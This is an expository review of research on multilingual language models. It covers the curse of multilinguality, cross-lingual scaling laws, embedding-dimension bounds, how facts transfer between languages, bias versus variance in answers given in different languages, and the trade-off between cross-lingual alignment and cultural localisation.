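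*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "curse of multilinguality". The researchers pretrained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested whether the models could judge if one sentence implies another. Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially for languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell across all languages, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Making the network 25% wider let a 30-language model match the 7-language one, but even 50% was not enough for 100 languages. The researchers attributed this shortfall to the vocabulary, which was fixed at 150,000 tokens for every model, so more languages had to share it.

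### Less room or less text?

With a fixed training budget, adding a language leaves less training text, as well as fewer parameters, for the others. Learning the new language may also interfere with what the model has learned about them.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of English text constant to separate these effects. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages got more than their natural share, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from finite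 capacity and noisy text in rare languages, rather than from the number of languages. But in natural proportions the added languages bring very little text, so they hardly compete for parameters. The result is therefore better evidence about adding hundreds of small languages than about adding ten large ones.

In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), adding languages lowered scores on the original four in all five benchmarks, even though every language kept the same amount of text and computation. A larger model more than recovered the losses. The models read images of text instead of tokens, so they have no vocabulary to divide among languages. Competition for vocabulary therefore can't be the whole explanation of the curse.

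Performance also declined despite additional text in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which covers the task of rewriting informal spellings in standard form. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average. With twelve, it had fallen by about 40% when the total text grew with each language, and by about 52% when the total stayed fixed.

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) looks for signs of limited capacity inside models. Multilingual models were worse than monolingual ones at distinguishing the senses of ambiguous words in English and Spanish. They also split more words into several tokens, and their vectors were spread less evenly across the available directions. Together with a measure of attention, these differences accounted for the gap in performance better than whether a model was multilingual,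 though this is only a correlation.

### What it costs to double the number of languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula that separates the need for parameters from the need for text. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 50 languages, in equal shares, and found that

loss = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β.

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. With one language, the formula reduces to a standard scaling law.

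The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that each language becomes harder to fit into a model of a given size as K grows, but each also needs less text of its own, as the negative ψ shows, because the model learns from the others.

Suppose K doubles and developers want the same loss for the least computing. The cheapest way is to keep each term constant. The size term gains a factor of 2^φ, so N must grow by a factor of 2^(φ/α). In a summary of the work, also called *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) put this factor at 1.18. By the same reasoning, each language needs only 83% as much text. For a model with a billion parameters and ten languages, this gives:

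| | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.18 billion |
| Tokens per language | 10 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Total tokens | 100 billion | 166 billion |
| Relative computing cost | 1 | 1.96 |

The formula also helps reconcile the conflicting experiments. If developers keep the model the same size and give each new language as much text as each existing one, doubling K raises the size term by 8% and lowers the data term by 3%. The published factors imply that α is about 0.46 and β about 0.15. In a model that makes the best use of its training compute, the data term is then about three times as large as the size term, so the two changes nearly cancel, which is consistent with the stable results of Foroutan and colleagues.

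If the total text stays fixed instead, each language gets half as much, and both terms rise by about 8%. Roughly three quarters of the added loss comes from the shortage of text. When a small model has plenty of text, the data term shrinks and most of the added loss comes from competition for parameters. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) found this pattern in more than 8,400 small models covering 250 languages. As the datasets grew, adding other languages began to hurt performance in both common and rare languages.

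These calculations use rounded figures and assume that each language makes up an equal share of the training text, which is rare in practice. Applying the formula to hundreds of languages also extrapolates well beyond the 50 used to fit it.

### Which languages help each other?

To compare individual pairs, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a target language and another on an equal mix of that language and a source language. They counted the tokens T that the mixed model needed to reach the first model's loss, and defined

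transfer score = 2 − T / (42 billion).

A score of 0 means the mixed model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the source language neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 would mean source text was as useful as target text. A negative score means the languages interfered.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. If these averages are on the scale just defined, the mixed models needed about 12% and 20% more target-language text, respectively, than the single-language models. Interference was therefore common, though weaker in larger models. This interference is compatible with a negative ψ, because the score measures the net effect of shared learning and competition for parameters.

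English was among the five most helpful source languages for 19 of 30 targets, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Help often went only one way. French and Spanish benefited each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi did not, and across all pairs the score in one direction was almost unrelated to the score in the other. Longpre and colleagues measured scores directly only among ten languages and estimated the rest from how fine-tuning a model on one language changed its loss on another.

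They suggest that a common script helps mainly because the languages share tokens. The results from the pixel models fit this explanation. These models have no tokens, and adding languages in a familiar script hurt them as much as adding languages in new scripts.

### Room for 7,000 languages in 30 dimensions

How much room would the languages need if a model arranged them as well as possible? Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, answer this for one kind of capacity, the number of dimensions in a vector. They start from a reference space that places every concept well, and call a multilingual space perfect if it meets two conditions:

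1. Within each language, the similarities between concepts have the same order as in the reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" there, *Hund* must be closer to *Katze* than to *bellen* in German.
2. Every concept is closer to its own translation in any language than to any other concept in any language.

Bafna and colleagues call the second condition "cross-lingual alignment", but it differs from alignment as defined earlier. The stretched layout of cats and dogs does not meet their condition, even though readouts carry over perfectly.

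The theorem requires a minimum angle between any two vectors. Without this requirement, putting all translations at the same point would meet both conditions with no extra dimensions. Because of it, no two languages share a vector, so the invariance gap of a "perfect" space is 1, the largest possible. Zhao and colleagues' theorem therefore does not imply that such a space must produce translation errors.

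To build such a space, Bafna and colleagues take each concept's reference vector and append a second vector that depends only on the language. This is the shifted layout of cats and dogs, with the shift in new dimensions. If both parts have length 1, the cosine similarity of two combined vectors is

½ · (similarity of the concepts + similarity of the language parts).

Within one language, the similarity between the language parts is always 1, so the order of similarities stays the same. Suppose no two different concepts in the reference space have a similarity above 0.9. Their similarity in the combined space is then at most ½ · (0.9 + 1) = 0.95. Translations are always more similar than this if the language parts have similarities above 0.9. To keep the languages distinct, we can also require those similarities to be at most 0.99. The language parts must then be between about 8° and 26°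 apart.

Each extra dimension multiplies the number of directions that can meet these limits. For these values the proof guarantees a factor of nearly 1.6, so doubling the number of languages takes only one or two more dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of K.

Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. To prove this, Bafna and colleagues give all the language parts one coordinate in common and choose the other 29 at random. The chance that a given pair breaks the limits is about one in 30 million. There are 24.5 million pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is 0.82. Since this is less than one, some arrangement must have no bad pairs.

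Logarithmic growth is also necessary. The K versions of a single concept must be a minimum angle apart, so caps drawn around them on the sphere, each with a radius of half that angle, don't overlap. The share of the sphere that each cap covers shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions increases, so the number of caps that fit can grow at most exponentially. K languages therefore need at least on the order of log K dimensions.

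The theorem assumes that all languages have the same concepts, but words such as *Waldeinsamkeit* could require extra dimensions. The theorem also leaves out the parameters that turn text into vectors. A model has to store what each language's words mean, and picking one of the 10,000! possible dictionaries for 10,000 words takes about 118,000 bits. For 7,000 unrelated languages, that is about 100 megabytes. A large model can easily hold that much, but the requirement grows in proportion to the number of languages, K, rather than to its logarithm.

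### What training finds instead

Bafna and colleagues also trained four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages, adding those with the most text first. They varied the total amount of text, the languages' shares of it, and whether they scored all the languages or only the first ten. They checked whether sentences had the same neighbours as in a strong English model, whether translations were nearest to each other, and how well the encoders predicted hidden words. The table shows the results as they added languages.

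| Total text | Shares | All languages | First ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equal | worse | worse |
| Fixed | Realistic | worse | stable or better on some measures |
| Growing | Equal | stable or better on some measures | stable or better on some measures |
| Growing | Realistic | worse | stable or better on some measures |

Scores generally held steady where the tested languages kept most of their text. A falling average can mislead. In the last row, the average fell because the new languages had little text and scored poorly, while scores for the first ten languages remained stable.

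Even the successful encoders differed from the ideal construction. In the one set-up where scores held up for all languages, differences between languages took up as much as half of the dimensions. The directions that encoded language also overlapped heavily with those that encoded meaning, whereas in the ideal construction the two are completely separate.

The theorem proves that a good arrangement exists, but training optimises the parameters only to predict hidden words, and an arrangement that wastes dimensions may predict them just as well. Limited text may also provide too little evidence of which words correspond. Similarly, an aligned solution almost certainly existed for Doshi and colleagues' synthetic languages, but networks trained without code-switching did not find it. Larger models might come closer to the ideal, but these encoders are too small to test that.

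### Can a shortage of capacity make languages share?

A model with too few parameters to store "house", *casa* and *Haus* separately might store one concept and link all three words to it. Limited capacity would then encourage sharing. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for signs of such compression in snapshots saved during pretraining. They used two sizes of BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model, and a small model of their own.

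For each of 200 concepts, they collected English sentences with and without it and machine-translated them. They then measured how well the activity of each neuron, a single unit in the network, predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. In each language, the 500 best predictors were the concept's "expert" neurons.

Early in training, languages had little in common by this measure. By the end, any two languages in the smaller BLOOM shared about a sixth of their experts for a concept. Two random sets of 500 such neurons would share only about 0.5%, since the model has roughly 100,000 of them. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Early in training, a classifier could also identify a text's language well from every layer, but by the end this had become harder in some layers, and its accuracy in the first layer was only 57%.

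Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the neurons influence what the model writes. They took the expert neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish text, fixed them at their typical level of activity for that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, it wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it wrote about them in English. Across all the concepts, fixing neurons found with Spanish text came to produce mostly English, and fixing those found with Swahili text never produced Swahili. The shared concepts were therefore biased towards languages with more training text.

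These results are good evidence that concepts become shared during training, but weaker evidence that a shortage of capacity causes the sharing. The larger BLOOM has about 13 times as many parameters, so a shortage should affect it less, yet it showed the same trends. Doshi and colleagues' theory also predicts that similarity grows during training without any shortage.

Dufter and Schütze's experiments with English and Fake-English test this more directly. Making the network much larger weakened the match between the two languages only modestly, unless the languages also had separate position vectors. A shortage of capacity may therefore matter most when little else connects the languages.

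## Do facts and skills learned in one language reach the others?

A model with shared concepts may still be unable to use a fact in every language. It might represent "Berlin" and "was born in" much the same way in English and German, yet name a person's birthplace correctly only in the language in which its training data described that person. This is hard to study in ordinary models, because outsiders don't know which facts appeared in which language in the training data. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on invented facts.

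### Facts in two invented languages

Each fact gave the city or year in which a made-up person was born or died. Two invented languages expressed these facts in fixed sentence patterns built from random tokens, usually with five patterns per language for each type of fact. The patterns had no tokens in common, but names, cities and years were written the same way in both languages.

Between 0% and 30% of the facts appeared in both languages. The rest appeared in only one, and the researchers tested whether models with about two million parameters could recall them in the other. The models recalled more than 99% of facts when tested in the original language with a new sentence pattern, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. One model recalled every year in the other language but not every city.

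To find out why, Blum and colleagues took each model's vectors just before the answer, for example after "Alice Brown was born in". They then calculated a "language unification score":

unification = average of (similarity across languages / similarity within a language).

Both similarities compare different wordings of the same fact. A score near 1 means that changing the language alters the vector no more than changing the sentence pattern does. This is stricter than alignment. In the shifted layout of cats and dogs, for example, readouts carry over perfectly, but a large shift would lower the score.

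The score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Models that transferred facts poorly went through an early phase in which their vectors grouped by language instead of by fact. The score worked about as well as a small cross-language test for choosing among 110 training runs. It has to be combined with accuracy in the original language, though, because an untrained network also scores about 1.

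The correlation alone doesn't show that merged representations cause facts to transfer, because having more facts in both languages increases both merging and transfer. Blum and colleagues therefore also changed the data in ways that should affect merging without adding any of these shared facts.

### Why a network keeps languages apart

Suppose that 70% of the people in one language's text were born in Madrid and 30% in Bern, and that the shares are reversed in the other language's text. Before a network has learned where each person was born, it does best by predicting the more common city. Its predictions will be right 70% of the time if it uses the language and half the time if it doesn't. Training therefore favours separating the languages early. Once the network has learned each person's birthplace, the language no longer improves its predictions, but traces of the separation remain.

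Blum and colleagues call a language **informative** if knowing it helps predict the answer, and **extractable** if the network can easily recognise it. They expected representations to stay separate when a language is both.

They varied informativeness by adding the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. The balanced version made each city and year equally common in both languages. In the imbalanced version, they added each fact in the language where its city or year was already more common. Transfer was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing the data improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages.

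In these experiments, the difference in content makes the network less likely to become invariant. Zhao and colleagues' theorem concerns the same kind of difference, and shows that it makes a network perform worse when invariance is forced on it.

To make the languages harder to recognise, the researchers split the text into single characters instead of whole words, and more facts transferred. When they wrote one language's patterns in capitals, which made it easy to recognise again, transfer fell. Using more sentence patterns also increased transfer if individual tokens did not identify the language. Using ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, did not increase it.

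This could explain why a shared script often helps in real models. Four recent open models tended to answer factual questions more consistently in languages that share more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But for facts that came from Chinese or Japanese, shared tokens explained at most 0.2% of the variation in accuracy. In earlier experiments with Fake-English, task skills also transferred almost as well without any shared words. Recalling a fact may depend more on spelling than task skills do, because the model has to recognise one particular name. Experiments with the invented languages could not test this, since those languages shared the same spelling for every name.

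### Removing facts from real text

Names appear in different scripts in English and Persian. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed information about 500 facts from Persian text, then continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of that text. They tested the model on each fact by having it choose the answer from five plausible candidates. For an Iranian's birthplace, the wrong candidates were other major Iranian cities.

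| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts it got right in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| All | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Minus sentences with both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Minus every sentence with the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Minus a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% |

Removing only the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer leaves clues in neighbouring sentences, so removing every mention of the subject is a cleaner test. The last row shows that the drop came from losing the facts, since removing a similar amount of other text caused no drop.

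With every mention removed, the model still got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for a model that had read no Persian. If it guessed 27.5% of the untransferred facts correctly, only about one fact in six transferred. Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred, while accuracy reached 46% to 51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million. Drawing the test's wrong answer options at random raised the 39.9% to 49.9%, so easy tests can make transfer look much better than it is.

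Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, fine-tuned existing models on questions and answers about 400 fictional people, covering all of them in English and half of them in a second language. They then asked each model about the other half in the second language. The best score was 47%, from a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters answering in French. The same model scored 15% in Japanese.

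Its answers about real people were far more consistent. Of the questions it answered correctly in English, it also got 94% right in both French and Japanese. Most of this agreement probably arises because its training data covered the same people in several languages. Alternatively, fine-tuning may store facts in a less accessible way than pretraining does. Either way, the same answer in two languages is weak evidence that a fact has transferred between them.

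Further training on text in the second language raised the score for Polish from 28% to 42%, but made almost no difference for Chinese. Lasik and colleagues also tried training that makes a model represent translations more similarly. This raised the scores of a three-billion-parameter model by more than 70% in Polish and Chinese, but did not help a one-billion-parameter model.

### Questions from one language's Wikipedia

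Outside researchers cannot remove facts from a commercial model's training data, but they can look for facts that probably appear there in only one language. For the benchmark *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) chose articles that exist in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia. For example, only the German edition has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

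Google's Gemini wrote a question about each article. Annotators then discarded questions about general knowledge and added any context that readers in other countries would need. For example, they specified the Israeli version in a question about the television show *Survivor*, so that the correct answer would not depend on the language of the question. The final set has 384 questions in all 12 languages, which models must answer without looking anything up.

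The benchmark's "overall" score is the share of cases where a model answers correctly in both the source language and a target language. Its "transfer" score is the share of target-language answers that are correct, counting only questions the model got right in the source language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored about 41% overall and 65% for transfer.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% overall with no help, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and 47.4% when it gave the article's title. With the text of the article in the source language, it scored 94.3%. The model could therefore understand the question and use text in another language to answer it, but often failed to recall the fact from memory.

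Names seem to cause much of this difficulty. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it knew in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses Latin letters, but only 23.5% of the facts it knew in Portuguese to Japanese. When Piratla, Jain and colleagues translated questions but kept the names in their source-language form, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost when answering in other languages (*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, 2025).

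A fact may appear in a model's training data in a given language even if that language's Wikipedia has no article on it. It could be in a news story, for example. Guo, Tsai and colleagues instead select time-sensitive facts in *LiveCLKTBench* and check them against the model's existing knowledge.

### Four measures of transfer

If a new model answers more questions correctly in Hindi, its knowledge may transfer better, or it may know more. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models on *ECLeKTic* and two reasoning benchmarks. On each benchmark, a model's source accuracy largely predicted its target accuracy, with a straight-line fit explaining more than 94% of the variation.

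They asked each question ten times in each language. Let s be the share of correct answers in the source language and t the average share in the target languages. Four measures summarise these results:

- **Target accuracy** is the average of t.
- **The gap** is the average of s − t.
- **The transfer score** is Σst / Σs, with the sums running over all questions.
- **The hardness-adjusted score** is the slope m of the line t = ms that best fits the questions.

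Bajpai and colleagues define the hardness-adjusted score as twice the average target accuracy a model would have if its values of s were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The doubling gives perfect transfer a score of 1. If target accuracy plotted against s is a straight line through zero, the score equals the line's slope.

A model that transfers perfectly can still have a transfer score below 1 if it answers inconsistently. Suppose t = s for every question, and the values of s are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of s² is then 1/3 and the average of s is 1/2, so the transfer score is only 2/3. The model would get the same score if we asked it each question twice in German and measured "transfer" from the first answer to the second. If it always answered correctly, it would score 1.

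The least-squares slope is m = Σst / Σs², so

transfer score = m · (Σs² / Σs).

The factor in brackets depends only on the source language. It rises as a model becomes more reliable there, even if transfer doesn't improve.

The table compares two OpenAI models on *ECLeKTic* and two Google models on a reasoning benchmark, MMLU-ProX-Lite. Source accuracy equals target accuracy plus the gap.

| Measure (%) | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 27B |
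|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 19.6 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 45.8 |
| Target accuracy | 18.0 | 25.4 | 14.2 | 39.4 |
| Gap | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Transfer score | 53.5 | 61.0 | – | – |
| Hardness-adjusted score | 80.1 | 82.2 | 58.4 | 77.2 |

The larger GPT-OSS model is clearly better at transfer when measured by target accuracy and the transfer score, but slightly worse when measured by the gap. The two models' hardness-adjusted scores are nearly the same, and their margins of error overlap. According to the formula above, about four fifths of the rise in the transfer score comes from greater reliability in the source language.

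For Gemma-3, the hardness-adjusted score shows a large improvement in transfer with size, even though the gap more than doubles. Weak models tend to have small gaps because a model that gets 17% right in English, for example, cannot have a gap of more than 17 points.

That score has weaknesses too, particularly for poor models. A model that picked at random among ten options on every try would score 53%. Its average s and t would both be 0.1, and chance variation over ten tries would make the average of s² equal to 0.019, so the slope would be 0.01/0.019. Gemma-3 1B's 58.4% is therefore poor evidence for Bajpai and colleagues' conclusion that transfer works even in very small models. The score also ignores questions that a model never answers correctly in the source language, even if it sometimes answers them correctly in others.

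### Reasoning is nearly solved, recall is not

The two reasoning benchmarks are MGSMv2, a corrected set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has exam questions in 29. Both treat English as the source language. Gemini 3 Flash had hardness-adjusted scores of 99.6% on MGSMv2 and 98.8% on MMLU-ProX-Lite, so on average it did almost as well in the other languages as in English. On *ECLeKTic* it scored 84.6%, the highest of the 20 models.

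Bajpai and colleagues also compared models trained on data from before and after January 2025. The medians below come from questions set aside to check the comparison.

| Benchmark | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| MGSMv2 | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 73.2% | 88.4% |
| *ECLeKTic* | 65.2% | 75.0% |

They describe both reasoning benchmarks as nearly solved for transfer and progress on *ECLeKTic* as stalled. "Stalled" is too strong for a rise of almost ten points. They base that description on another analysis, which moved some newer models into the older group to get the best fit and found no difference between the two groups on *ECLeKTic*. The comparison ends with models from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Some newer models' training data may also have included the test questions.

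Reasoning may transfer more easily because the model can do it in one language. When the Gemini models wrote out their reasoning before answering, at least 95% of it was in English, whatever the language of the question. They still need to understand the problem and report the result in the other language, but they can do the mathematics in English. Written reasoning also helps with recall. Turning it off cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardness-adjusted score on *ECLeKTic* from 81.7% to 60.4%.

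Script made almost no difference on the reasoning benchmarks, but on *ECLeKTic* the models averaged 79% between languages with the same script and 62% between languages with different scripts. This contrast fits the evidence that names are the main obstacle, since a mathematics problem rarely depends on recognising a particular person or place.

### Wrong knowledge or less certainty?

When a model answers a question correctly in Hindi but not in Hebrew, it may be unable to retrieve the fact in Hebrew. Or the same answer may be the most probable in both languages, but less probable in Hebrew, so the model gives other answers more often. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Piratla and colleagues argue that variance causes most of the gap between languages in large models.

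They assume that a model gives every possible answer a score and picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(α × score). A larger α makes it more consistent. In the target language, one of two things happens to each question:

- with probability π, the scores stay the same but α may be smaller, so the favourite answer is unchanged but less dominant;
- with probability 1 − π, the scores change and a different answer becomes the favourite.

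The table gives an example with three possible answers and half the source language's α in the target.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Agreement on one try | Agreement after many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | 80% | 10% | 10% | | |
| Target, more variance | 58.6% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 51% | 100% |
| Target, biased | 20.7% | 58.6% | 20.7% | 24% | 0% |

Repeating the question in each language and taking the most common answer shows whether the languages disagree because of variance or bias. Voting brings their answers closer together if the cause is variance, but makes them disagree more consistently if it is bias.

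The model makes a second prediction. If p is the probability of the favourite answer in the source language, m the number of possible answers and γ the ratio of the target's α to the source's, then without bias the favourite's probability in the target is at least

1 / [1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) · ((1 − p)/p)^γ].

In the example, this gives 58.6% when p is 80% and 88% when p is 99%. The gap should therefore nearly disappear on questions the model answers very consistently in the source language.

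Piratla and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten answers per question. On *ECLeKTic*, they converted the answers into vectors and measured the distance between the source and target averages. The distance shrank steadily as they averaged more answers. For about 90% of questions, it became as small as the usual distance between correct answers in different languages, so they estimated π at about 0.9. On a multiple-choice test that mixes languages within a question, the estimate was 0.95. Agreement between languages also rose with consistency in the source language, as predicted.

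One question was when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharati was founded (1992). With its usual randomness, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers that averaged 1991.7 but typically varied by about eight years. With the randomness turned off, it answered 1986 every time. Removing randomness can therefore introduce bias, so the researchers averaged repeated answers instead.

They also reduced variance by putting five translations of each question in the prompt, leaving out any in the source language's script. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in target languages from 49.0% to 54.5% and lowered its accuracy in source languages from 59.9% to 57.6%, so the gap shrank from 10.9 points to 3.1. The translations came from the benchmark, so ordinary users would have to produce their own.

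The estimate of 0.9 is probably too high for individual languages. Piratla and colleagues averaged the answers over all 11 target languages before comparing them with the source, so a consistent error in Japanese alone would mostly disappear in the average. An average can also be right when the model's top answer is wrong. If half of a model's guesses are 1982 and half are 2002, they average 1992, a year the model never guessed. The multiple-choice result avoids this problem because it compares top answers directly, but it covers only five European languages.

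Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, compared ways of prompting six models. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy on *ECLeKTic* by 6 points, and reasoning in English raised it by 9. Prompting the model to consider where the fact came from and then choose a language raised it by 15, with about as much computation as reasoning in the original language. The choice of language clearly matters, but this is also consistent with the variance account, which predicts more correct answers in a language where the model is more certain. A better test would check whether voting over many answers in the original language works as well as switching languages.

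Small models provide clearer evidence of bias. Oji and colleagues' method always takes the candidate with the highest probability, so random variation between tries cannot explain the errors. Most facts learned in English still did not transfer to Persian, so the model usually gave a wrong answer the highest probability there. That model had 572 million parameters and had not been trained on the names in Persian, while Piratla and colleagues studied far larger models and limit their conclusions to languages with plenty of training text. Voting is therefore a reasonable remedy for a large model in a major language, but for a small model or a rarely mentioned name it may only make the wrong answer more consistent.

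## What is lost when every language gets the same answer?

The share of water in the human body is the same whichever language someone asks in, but the right emergency number may not be. A person who asks in English may need 911, while one who asks in Spanish may need 112. Studies of factual transfer count a difference between languages as a failure, but questions about emergency numbers, tax deadlines or customary greetings shouldn't get the same answer for everyone.

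### The least possible error

Suppose people use two languages equally often, and a fraction p of their questions have a different right answer in each language. Suppose also that a model encodes every question exactly as it encodes the question's translation, so it cannot distinguish the two languages.

The model then answers "911" with the same probability q in both languages. It is right with probability q in English and at most 1 − q in Spanish, since it gives only one answer at a time. Averaged over the two languages, it is right at most half the time. The same holds for every question whose answers differ, so

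error ≥ p/2.

If the correct answer differs between two equally used languages for a fraction p = 10% of questions, a model that gives the same answer in both gets at least 5% of all questions wrong. If one language is used less, the minimum error is p times that language's share of questions. When only 5% of questions are in Spanish and the rest are in English, the overall error can be as low as 0.5%, but only if the model always gives the English answer, which makes 10% of its Spanish answers wrong. With K equally used languages that each need a different answer for the fraction p of questions, the minimum rises to p(1 − 1/K).

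In the corpus-mismatch theorem, the languages differ only in their mix of texts, so an encoder that gives translations the same vector makes no errors. Here that encoder fails because the same question needs a different answer in each language.

Language-invariance, however, need not cause any errors here. Suppose English speakers are in Britain and Spanish speakers are in Spain. A model answers two questions by pointing left or right: which side of the road people drive on (left in Britain, right in Spain) and which side of the car the driver sits on (right in Britain, left in Spain). An encoder could give the Spanish road question the same vector as the English seat question, and the Spanish seat question the same vector as the English road question. If both questions are equally common in each language, the representation is invariant and every answer is right, even though p is 100%. The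 p/2 bound depends on whether translations have the same vectors, not on whether the languages have the same overall distribution of vectors.

A small difference between those vectors can remove the bound. If we measure the invariance gap ε for each question separately, the bound becomes p(1 − ε)/2. In the shifted layout of cats and dogs, ε is 1 and the bound is zero. Real models resemble that layout, so the bound does not require them to make these errors. They still make such errors because a model can encode the language without using it to choose the answer.

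### What alignment methods gain and lose

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured both sides of this problem in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 48 layers. They compared four ways of bringing languages closer together:

- **Translated instructions:** fine-tune the model on 6,000 English requests and replies, translated into six other languages.
- **Matching middle layers:** alternate this fine-tuning with a training goal that makes the layer-24 vectors of translations similar and those of unrelated sentences dissimilar.
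- **Preference training:** teach the model to prefer a reply in the language of the question to the same reply in another language.
- **Steering towards English:** leave the model's parameters alone, but add the average difference between English and non-English vectors at layer 20 while it runs.

"Transfer" was the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions with the same answers in every language. "Localisation" was the change on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in particular countries. Han and colleagues removed the country from each BLEnD question, so the language was the only clue to where the person asking might be. They call a fall in this score cultural erasure. The table gives averages over Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

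| Method | Global MMLU | Transfer | BLEnD | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | | 47.6% | |
| Steering towards English | 59.1% | +0.3 | 47.0% | −0.6 |
| Translated instructions | 59.7% | +0.9 | 46.9% | −0.7 |
| Preference training | 60.8% | +1.9 | 44.3% | −3.4 |
| Matching middle layers | 61.2% | +2.3 | 45.0% | −2.7 |

Every method improved transfer and reduced localisation, and the two that improved transfer most also reduced localisation most. However, Han and colleagues trained those two with ten times the learning rate they used for translated instructions, so the model changed more at each step. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from the higher learning rate rather than closer alignment. The training text was also translated from English, which could favour American answers under any method. Steering towards English avoids both problems because it involves no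 training, but its effects were small.

### Steering the two separately

To test whether the model still had the local knowledge, Han and colleagues calculated a second steering vector, the average difference between the model's vectors for BLEnD questions with and without the country's name. Adding this "local" vector at layer 20 raised the BLEnD score of the model trained on translated instructions from 46.9% to 48.1%. Adding it at layer 28 raised the score to 54.5%, with almost no effect on Global MMLU.

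The English vector worked best at layer 20. The two vectors point in related directions in the early layers but are nearly perpendicular around layer 28, so adding one there hardly moves the representation along the other. Han and colleagues therefore added the English vector at layer 20 and the local one at layer 28. This raised the original model's scores to 55.4% on BLEnD and 59.4% on Global MMLU.

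Steering did not remove the loss from alignment. With both vectors, the preference-trained model reached only 50.9% on BLEnD, and its gap behind the original model widened from 3.4 points before steering to 4.5 points afterwards. A different vector or further training might recover more, so the result doesn't establish Han and colleagues' conclusion that alignment irretrievably destroys some cultural knowledge. The local vector may also partly supply the missing context, because it comes from questions that named the country, and this makes the gains from steering harder to interpret.

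Other studies find that cultural differences emerge after the middle layers, though they disagree about where. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) decoded answers from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Answers typical of a country linked to the prompt's language became much more common around layers 22 to 25 of 32. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) transplanted vectors between prompts about different cultures' mythologies in 18 models. The transplants had little effect in the first third of the layers and changed the model's preferred name most often in the last quarter. But a transplant just before the output partly copies the finished answer, so the late peak is weaker evidence than the small early effect.

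### Learning from agreement across languages

A model's cultural knowledge can also improve when it is shared across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about a culture several times in both English and the local language. They used the language with the more consistent answers as the teacher, translated its most typical answer, and trained the model to give that answer in the other language, along with a critique of its earlier attempt.

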